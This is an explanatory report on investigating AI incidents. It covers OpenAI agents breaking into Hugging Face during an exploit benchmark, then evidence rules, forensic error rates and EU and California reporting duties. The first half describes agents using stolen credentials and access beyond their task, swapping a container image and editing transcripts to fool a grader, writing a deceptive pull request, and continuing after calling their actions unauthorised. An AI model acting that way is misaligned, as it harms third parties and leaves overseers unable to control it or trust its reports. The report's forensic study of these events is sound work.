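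Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes further evidence that several researchers found without access to either company's systems. They examined links from a public link-shortening service, where the agents had stored pieces of code in nearly a million links, each giving the address of the next. The researchers reassembled over 80,000 scripts and messages. One script scanned Hugging Face's internal network, and another chain of links referred to OpenAI's internal package server. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own evidence but had not known about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months. Investigators should therefore search outside services that an attacker used, even after both the victim and the culprit have published their findings.

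### Did the agents alter any models?

Hugging Face's finding that no public model was altered matters to everyone who downloads from it, because the agents had gained write access as well as read access. noze reports that they gained permission to change the company's code and to open pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before accepting. They had also found 14 credentials for users' accounts, and OpenAI confirms that those accounts could write to the Hugging Face platform. Someone with such a credential could replace a model in the user's account without breaking into anything else.

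The checks noze describes mostly concern Hugging Face's own software. The company looked for unauthorised commits, branches (separate lines of development) and changes to its automated processes, and found none. Its published software packages and container images, which bundle programs with everything they need to run, still had the expected hashes. The agents had read one internal database but had not written to it.

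The evidence about hosted models is less direct. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted apps). It used the stronger phrase "verified clean" only for container images and packages, and described no check of the model files. The later reconstruction, as quoted by Schneier on Security, states more firmly that the attack did not affect them. To check this for a particular model, an investigator would want a list of every change made with the stolen credentials and a comparison of the current files with hashes from before 9 July. The company advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity.

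The accounts also seem to conflict about the code. OpenAI reports that on 13 July the agents modified a private Hugging Face repository, opened a draft pull request and made the company's automated testing system run a small program that contacted an outside server. Someone then closed the pull request and deleted the branch before anything reached a released product. This is hard to reconcile with a finding of no unauthorised commits or branches, though Hugging Face may have meant the code that remained after the branch was deleted. An investigator should ask for the hosting service's activity log, because a search of the surviving branches might miss one that existed for only a few minutes.

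In one clear case of tampering inside OpenAI, the agents replaced a trusted container image in the package server's store with one they controlled, hoping that a test machine would load it and let them pass. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any machine ran the new image. If one had, the test would have given a misleading result about the model's abilities, even though nobody had changed its weights.

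### Which agent did what?

Naming OpenAI left open which agents had acted and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to answer both questions in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another on the package server.

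The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Some activity was still missing, partly because resetting an agent's virtual computer erased its recent history.

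OpenAI's systems made it hard to tell the agents apart. Many shared a login for the package server by design, so its access records could not identify individual agents. On the message board, anyone could post under any name. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically after one accidentally posted as another. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but not which model that was. At least one agent accepted a signed message without checking it.

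Reused tools were also an unreliable guide to who was responsible. OpenAI says that on 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the package server. An investigator who assumed that the same tools meant the same attacker would have blamed the wrong model.

It can also be hard to say which agent was responsible for a joint action, and a report that named only the agent that typed the final command would leave out most of the contributions. One agent discovered how to make Hugging Face's server reveal its own files, another repeated the method and published it, and a third was the first to take control of a server. Other agents mainly assigned work. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received tasks directly or indirectly from a single coordinator.

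### What were the agents trying to do?

Schneier on Security quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. That was a reasonable inference, since the only customer content the agents read was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. The transcripts point to a somewhat different motive.

In ExploitGym, an agent proves that it has broken into a program by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents involved had already worked out the correct flag by cheating. They had also read a paper on the test and believed that a grader would check whether they had used the intended weakness in the program. Wijk and colleagues therefore conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool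 it. The agents were wrong about the grader, because OpenAI's version checked only the flag.

The test had encouraged this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, but the agents rarely gave up. This is strong evidence that the attack began because the agents could not complete their assigned tasks, rather than because they were hostile to Hugging Face.

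There is also evidence that the agents avoided some kinds of damage. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, one of Hugging Face's investigators, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This supports the finding that the agents had no interest in altering public models, but a lack of motive is weaker evidence that the models are unchanged than a matching hash is.

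### Did they know it was wrong?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which leaves a record of their decisions that human suspects rarely provide. One agent wrote that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the scope of its task, but continued. A second agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused until another agent posted "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

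If a person had written these notes, they would be good evidence of knowledge. From an agent, they show at least that the relevant considerations appeared in its reasoning and did not stop it. They don't show what caused the decision, because a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced it. To find the cause, researchers could rerun the same model many times in copies of the situation, changing one thing each time. For example, they could give it tasks it can solve, remove the messages from other agents, or tell it that the grader checks only the flag. If the attacks stop after one of these changes, the condition that was changed was probably necessary for them.

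If the model is available, investigators can put an AI agent through the same week hundreds of times, an advantage they don't have with a human suspect. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI in advance also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious.

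OpenAI's own review partly explains where the behaviour came from. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training process rewarded them for it. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. If so, nobody planted the behaviour, and an investigator searching the training data for sabotage would have found an ordinary reward that favoured cheating.

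Concealment is harder to interpret in agents than in people. The agent that opened the draft pull request gave it an inaccurate, harmless-looking description, which was plainly deceptive. Many agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents that explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts wanted to fool the automatic grader, not human investigators. A falsified record therefore shows that an agent meant to deceive, but an investigator still has to find out whether the target was a person or an automated system.

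### The people behind the agents

OpenAI describes the attack as actions "that no human directed", but people had made decisions that allowed it. They had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and they had missed or misjudged several warnings, which OpenAI's report lists. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious network activity to agents taking ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. When the agents' activity brought down the package server on 4 July, the leaders handling the response did not realise that the agents had been communicating. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had internet access again the next day.

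None of this suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face, but it does show why investigators shouldn't stop once they have identified an agent. They also need to ask who chose the task, who gave the agent its access, what warnings those people had and what they did about them. Schneier on Security asks why nobody had charged OpenAI under the main US law against computer intrusion, and compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. A court would have to decide whether this kind of carelessness is an offence.

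The same questions apply if an AI agent alters a model. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to improve a benchmark score, and the agent adds the test questions to the training data. The access log may show only the account of the engineer who started the agent, whether that engineer ordered the change, failed to prevent it or knew nothing about it. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the engineer's instructions to the agent, the agent's transcript and a separate login for each agent.

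### When the suspect keeps the records

An agent's transcript is valuable evidence only if the agent could not edit it. In the Hugging Face case, some agents learned to run one command while the transcript showed another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts also showed the agents setting up the method. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler changes. Their copy of the message board was made on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of OpenAI's systems to delete messages fairly easily. They saw no sign that any agent had done so.

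Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, often running to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to rely on AI to read them. They used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. For example, its account of the draft pull request did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it had lied, but were not confident they would have caught one. Having a model from a different developer read the transcripts as well would reduce this risk, as long as people check the most important passages themselves.

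Asking an agent what it did is even less reliable. For example, an agent might take a routine instruction as permission to switch off its monitoring software, then deny having done so when asked later.

An agent that falsely denies an action may be lying, but it may also have lost the record of what it did or failed to connect the question with it. Investigators can check the exact text in the agent's input when it answered. If that text included the command that disabled the monitoring, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. If a reset or a shortened history had removed the command, the agent may have had no way to know. Either way, evidence of what happened has to come from logs on a machine that the agent could not control.

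## What evidence would stand up before a court or regulator?

Even if the suspect couldn't have edited a log, the party offering it still has to persuade a judge who knows nothing about the system that produced it. Courts ask whether evidence is authentic, meaning that it is what the party offering it claims, and separately whether an expert's conclusions from it are reliable. A tampered weight file can be authentic, because the party offering it may claim only that it ran on a certain server on 4 May. An expert's conclusions from a scan of that file are reliable only if the scanner works.

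### Is the record genuine?

In US federal courts, Rule of Evidence 901(a) sets a low bar for authenticity. The party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. A witness who knows the item often provides this, but since December 2017 a written certificate has been able to replace the witness for many digital records. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) explains the two rules that allow this:

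- **Rule 902(13)** covers records that an electronic system generates, such as a server log. A qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results.
- **Rule 902(14)** covers copies of data. A qualified person certifies that the copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes.

A technician at a model hub could certify the upload log, and the investigator who copied the suspect weights could certify the copy. The other side must receive written notice and a chance to inspect the log and the copy. If it doesn't dispute them, neither the technician nor the investigator has to appear in court just to authenticate them. To block the evidence, the other side needs credible grounds for suspecting that somebody edited it, such as a break in a hash chain, and not just the possibility that somebody could have.

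A certificate covers only what the machine recorded, so it can't establish who was using an account. In *United States v. Browne*, a 2016 case, Facebook's records could show that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times. To link the defendant to an account in the name "Billy Button", the court relied on his statement to the police, victims who had met him, and a phone found at his home. An investigator whose log names only Ben's account needs similar evidence that Ben was using it.

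A certificate also cannot replace an expert's analysis. Because criminal defendants have a constitutional right to confront witnesses, a certificate may be enough to admit a laboratory machine's printout but not a chemist's written opinion about it. By the same reasoning, prosecutors could certify a list of changed weights, but someone would have to testify that the pattern suggests a merged adapter. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) adds that courts disagree about whether one expert may rely on another analyst's report prepared for the case. Whoever ran the test should therefore be available to testify.

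Courts sometimes mix up authenticity and reliability. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate evidence by showing that the system behind it produces accurate results, which is a question of reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, found 19 federal opinions from 2020 to early 2026 that discussed this rule. In one, the court rejected certificates for tracking data from a UPS truck because they did not address the system's accuracy. A certificate for a training log should therefore explain how the logging system works and how its operator checks it.

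### Is the method reliable?

Rule 702 governs expert testimony. The party calling the expert must convince the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough data, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested five things for judges to consider:

- whether anyone has tested the method, or could
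- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

A method doesn't have to satisfy all five criteria. According to the official notes to *Rule 702* (2023) in the U.S. Code, judges usually admit expert testimony, and the party calling the expert doesn't have to prove that the conclusion is correct. But judges may also ask whether the expert has dealt with obvious alternative explanations. An expert who attributed the stray Thai characters in Anthropic's model output to sabotage without checking for a server bug would be open to challenge.

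A 2023 amendment tightened Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony. In the accompanying notes, the rules committee advises forensic experts not to claim complete certainty if their method is subjective, and advises judges to get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible. Capra (2024), the committee's reporter, writes that testimony about a "zero rate of error" is impermissible. Experts testifying about whether two models are related could easily overstate their certainty in this way, because even a very small p-value doesn't rule out a mislabelled file.

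### Lessons from older forensic methods

The amendment began with a 2016 call from Eric Lander, who was helping to lead a review of forensic science by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). PCAST's report, published that September, examined methods that compare features such as fingerprints, marks on bullets and bite marks. It argued that an examiner's experience can't replace measured error rates. Researchers should measure those rates by testing examiners on many samples without giving them the correct answers.

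Fingerprint comparison passed PCAST's review, while bite-mark analysis fell far short. The false positive rate for fingerprints could still be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. For matching bullets to guns, PCAST found only one suitable study, and its results meant the false positive rate could be up to 1 in 46.

These figures are upper bounds, meaning the highest error rates compatible with the results at 95% confidence. If a test makes no errors in n trials, its upper bound is

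1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The same approach makes some of the tests on AI models look much less precise:

| Test | False alarms on clean or unrelated models | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's backdoor scanner | 0 of 13 | 0% | 21% |
| Zeng and colleagues' search for edited neurons | 3 of 31 | 9.7% | 23% |
| modelDNA's kinship test | 0 of 107 pairs | 0% | 2.8% |
| Bulut's reading of weight differences | 7 of 320 | 2.2% | 4.1% |

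Even these bounds may be too low. They hold only if the trials were independent and resembled real cases, but the same model often appears in several pairs, and the people who designed the tests also chose the models. PCAST wanted several independent groups to test each method. It also distinguished between whether a method works in principle and whether an examiner has applied it properly in a particular case. If a scanner has been tested only on models with up to 14 billion weights, its error rate on a model with a trillion weights is unknown.

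NIST's 2022 scientific review, *Digital Investigation Techniques*, was more favourable to ordinary digital forensics. It found that the established techniques rest on sound computer science and that the main difficulty is keeping up with new technology. A single error rate is less informative for these techniques because software errors are seldom random. A faulty copying program will usually make the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur, so examiners test copying programs on data with known contents. The same reasoning applies to hash checks and log analysis. Kinship tests and backdoor scans are more like fingerprint comparison, so courts should expect measured error rates for them.

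### What if no expert presents the AI's findings?

Investigators already use language models to read weight differences, training files and agents' transcripts. Rule 702 applies if an expert relies on such a tool, but it doesn't clearly apply if a party offers the output without an expert, or through someone who only ran the tool. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit (reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

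In August 2025 the rules committee published a draft Rule 707, which would have required "machine-generated" evidence to meet the same standards as an expert's testimony. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some thought the rule was premature. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the draft. A revised draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice and ordinarily requires an expert to explain the system.

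The Advisory Committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is necessary, according to the Lawyers for Civil Justice submission *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule more than three years away, and the *Texas Law Review* essay gives December 2029 as the earliest date.

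If the revised draft became law, it would probably affect a model's description of its own fine-tuning more than a record of the malicious answer the model gave when an investigator entered a trigger. The jury would have to accept the description as true, whereas the malicious answer is itself the behaviour under investigation. The draft's notes suggest that validation studies with a low error rate could make up for the inability to explain how a system works. The adapter that made models confess would struggle to meet that standard because it also produced false confessions.

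The committee is also drafting Rule 901(c), on AI-made forgeries, to hold in reserve. A party who alleged that generative AI had fabricated an item would need to present evidence. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. The rule could cover a transcript forged by a language model, but not a log that an administrator had edited by hand. Furman reports that only 15 judges in a survey had dealt with alleged deepfakes.

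### How does England differ?

England puts more emphasis on checking methods before a case begins. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) notes that the forensic science regulator's 2023 code requires laboratories to validate their methods and keep records that let another competent practitioner reproduce the work. Part 19 of the Criminal Procedure Rules separately requires expert evidence to be objective and unbiased.

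English courts have been more trusting of ordinary computer records, and have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. The Post Office used figures from Horizon, an accounting system that turned out to be faulty, to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. In 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption. An engineer accused on the basis of an AI company's training logs could find it similarly hard to challenge them, because the accuser would hold most of the evidence that the logs were wrong.

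Other legal systems are considering new rules too. Ontario, Canada, expected to have a text in November, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

### How do the methods compare?

The table rates the main methods on questions a judge or opposing expert would likely ask. "Real case" includes company investigations and public disputes as well as trials. No published court decision seems to have tested any method designed specifically for AI models.

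| Method | Known error rate? | Independently replicated? | Hard to forge or evade? | Developer's help needed? | Used in a real case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature check | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a safe reference | Only for the reference | Yes, routinely |
| Training and access logs | No | Varies by case | Only with outside copies or hashes | Usually | Yes |
| Repeating the training | Small models only | Partly | Depends on the scheme | Yes | None known |
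| Kinship test on weights | Yes, under assumptions | Partly | Moderately | Not for open weights | Public disputes |
| Kinship test on outputs | Partly | Little | No | No | Public disputes |
| Planted watermark | For false matches | Partly | No | Mark owner's help | None known |
| Comparison with a clean copy | For differences, not their meaning | Little | With a safe reference | Often | None known |
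| Backdoor scan | Poorly | Little | No | For closed weights | Contest only |
| Replay of a known trigger | Measured in each case | Easy to do | Yes, with authentic weights | For closed weights | Contest only |
| Data tracing | Poorly | Partly | No | Usually | None known |

**Hashes** get the best ratings because two different files almost never share a hash by accident and any laboratory can repeat the calculation. Rule 902(14) already relies on them. A public signing log may supply the reference hash without the developer's help. But a hash mismatch proves only that the files differ.

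**Logs** have no general error rate because one company may record every command and another almost nothing. An administrator can also rewrite them undetected unless someone outside the company holds a copy or a recent hash. Even so, logs have been the most useful evidence in practice. Anthropic used dated records to explain its three bugs, and matching records from two companies linked OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

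**Repeated training** gets a mixed rating because researchers have forged records for the original Proof-of-Learning scheme, but exact repetition leaves much less room for cheating. Nobody has demonstrated exact repetition at the scale of a frontier model, and it requires the developer's data, code and checkpoints.

**Kinship tests on weights** can have exact false positive rates if their assumptions about random starting weights hold. Other researchers have tested several of them on a shared benchmark, but not against every way of disguising a derived model. Tests on outputs are weaker because their error rate depends heavily on the choice of control models, and because the suspect model's owner can alter its outputs. People have used both kinds of test in disputes over open models, including Pangu and Llama3-V.

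**Watermarks** make it possible to calculate the chance of a false match precisely if the owner committed to the secret in advance. They rate low for resistance because a thief can easily hide most of them. The person who planted the mark has to reveal the secret.

**Comparison with a clean copy** only requires subtracting one set of weights from the other, so an opposing expert can verify that they differ. Interpreting the difference is less reliable, because most error rates come from one team's tests on small models. A dishonest party could also supply a bad reference copy.

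**Backdoor scans** are better for finding leads than for proving a case. Researchers have done few tests of them on clean models, and attackers have trained backdoors to evade some of them. Another team tried only the first step of Microsoft's scanner and had little success. Replaying a trigger gets a separate rating because the investigator can measure the trigger's effect on the model in question, and anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

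**Data tracing** gets a poor rating for error rates because its results depend on the method and how the investigator measures the behaviour. Shan and colleagues' method did much worse in another team's tests than in their own. Someone can also submit a false report to incriminate a rival. Retraining without the suspected data gives better evidence but usually requires the developer's records.

How much these findings can establish depends on the investigators' access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect investigators with the weights and training data to be able to report a cause in detail, though explaining it to a court will be hard. Those with only deployment records can usually offer probabilities and a partial reconstruction. Outsiders, who see only a model's behaviour, will find it hardest to get their conclusions admitted.

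### Combining two findings

Several findings can be convincing together even if none is enough alone. A likelihood ratio (LR) measures the strength of each one:

LR = P(finding if there was tampering) / P(finding if there wasn't)

Suppose that the odds of tampering are 1 to 1,000 before anyone examines a model. The investigator then finds two things, each of which would always appear after tampering:

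- The training log records an unapproved change to a data file. Such an entry also appears in 1% of innocent cases, so the ratio is 1/0.01 = 100.
- The data file's hash doesn't match the hash in the log. This also happens in 2% of innocent cases, so the ratio is 1/0.02 = 50.

If the findings are independent, the investigator can multiply the ratios:

(1/1,000) × 100 × 50 = 5

The odds are now 5 to 1 in favour of tampering, a probability of about 83%.

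However, both findings depend on the same log. Suppose that a software fault corrupts the log in 1% of innocent cases, and always creates both a false entry and a wrong hash. Suppose also that this fault is the only innocent explanation for the entry, while undocumented updates account for the other 1% of mismatched hashes. Any innocent case with the entry will then have the mismatch too. Once the investigator has found the entry, the mismatch adds nothing, and its ratio falls to 1:

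(1/1,000) × 100 × 1 = 0.1

The odds are only 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Ten more findings from the log wouldn't help if the same fault produced all of them. If a fraction f of innocent cases has such a fault, the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/f, no matter how many findings there are. Forgery has the same effect, because someone who can rewrite one entry to frame a colleague can rewrite others to match.

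The investigator needs evidence from outside that log, such as a hash from the dataset's publisher or a record from the cloud provider. Even separate systems can share a weakness if they use the same clock or the same administrator controls them.

Wrongly assuming that events are independent can be badly misleading. At Sally Clark's murder trial in England in 1999, a medical expert put the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers at 1 in 73 million. He had squared an estimate of 1 in 8,543 for one death, which treats the deaths as independent even though brothers share genes and a home. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions in 2003, mainly because the defence had not seen important medical results.

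The ratios of 100 and 50 are invented. To estimate real ones, researchers would need to know how often untampered training pipelines produce unapproved changes and mismatched hashes, and there seem to be no published figures. An expert who gives a court a precise probability of tampering should have to explain where each number came from.

### What must companies record and report?

Regulators usually don't have to follow courtroom rules of evidence before they start an inquiry, but they still need records. Four articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logs and incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure:

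| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | Systems must be able to log events automatically, including those that help identify risks and major changes |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| 26 | Organisations using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months and report serious incidents to the provider and authorities |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them |

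Article 73 gives providers ten days to report a death and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule could prevent the kind of update that left the regulator in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example with a different model to test.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 73 kept its original date of August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are also postponed, so it will probably have little effect until those rules apply. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models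 already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

These duties would miss many cases of tampering. Six months of logs may not go back to when someone planted a backdoor, and the logs mainly cover a system in use rather than its training. The reporting duty covers serious incidents, which involve death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A company that finds a backdoor before it does any harm may have nothing to report.

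California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law covers unauthorised changes to model weights only if they result in death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A secretly biased model would usually fall into neither category.

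### Who can demand the weights?

A victim of tampering generally can't force a provider to hand over its weights without legal process. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant files from the other if the burden is proportionate, and can subpoena companies outside the case. The provider may not be the only source of evidence. Staeves and colleagues point out that renting training hardware can leave contracts, payment records and usage logs, and that data one company deletes may survive at another. In a criminal investigation, the authorities can also seek a search warrant.

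Copyright litigation shows that courts will order AI companies to disclose sensitive records. In a case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers' experts also searched OpenAI's training data on computers that the company controlled. A similar arrangement could let an investigator examine weights without taking a copy.

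Trade secrets usually affect how a party discloses evidence, rather than whether it must. A US judge can restrict the material to outside lawyers and named experts, require them to work on an isolated computer and seal parts of the court file. But secrecy can still disadvantage a defendant. Singh and Devi cite *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to use a risk score from the proprietary program COMPAS at sentencing. The court warned that the score could not be the only basis for the decision and acknowledged that secrecy made it harder for the defendant to challenge the score. A company that accuses an employee on the basis of a secret backdoor scanner should expect the employee's expert to ask to test it.

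Under the EU's AI Act, market authorities can demand the documentation and training data of a high-risk system. They can demand source code only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. The article that grants these powers doesn't mention weights, so a provider might dispute a request for them. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can require access to conduct its own evaluations, including through programming interfaces or source code. Officials must protect trade secrets in both cases.

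SB 53 gives California no comparable power to inspect weights. It exempts incident reports from public records requests and lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. Developers must keep the unredacted versions for five years, so later investigators may still be able to obtain them.

A business that depends on a hosted model can use its contract to require the provider to keep the exact model version and relevant logs after a reported incident, and to give them to an independent examiner under a confidentiality agreement. The business then doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit or a regulator to have the evidence examined. It would need to negotiate these terms before an incident, while the provider still has a reason to agree.
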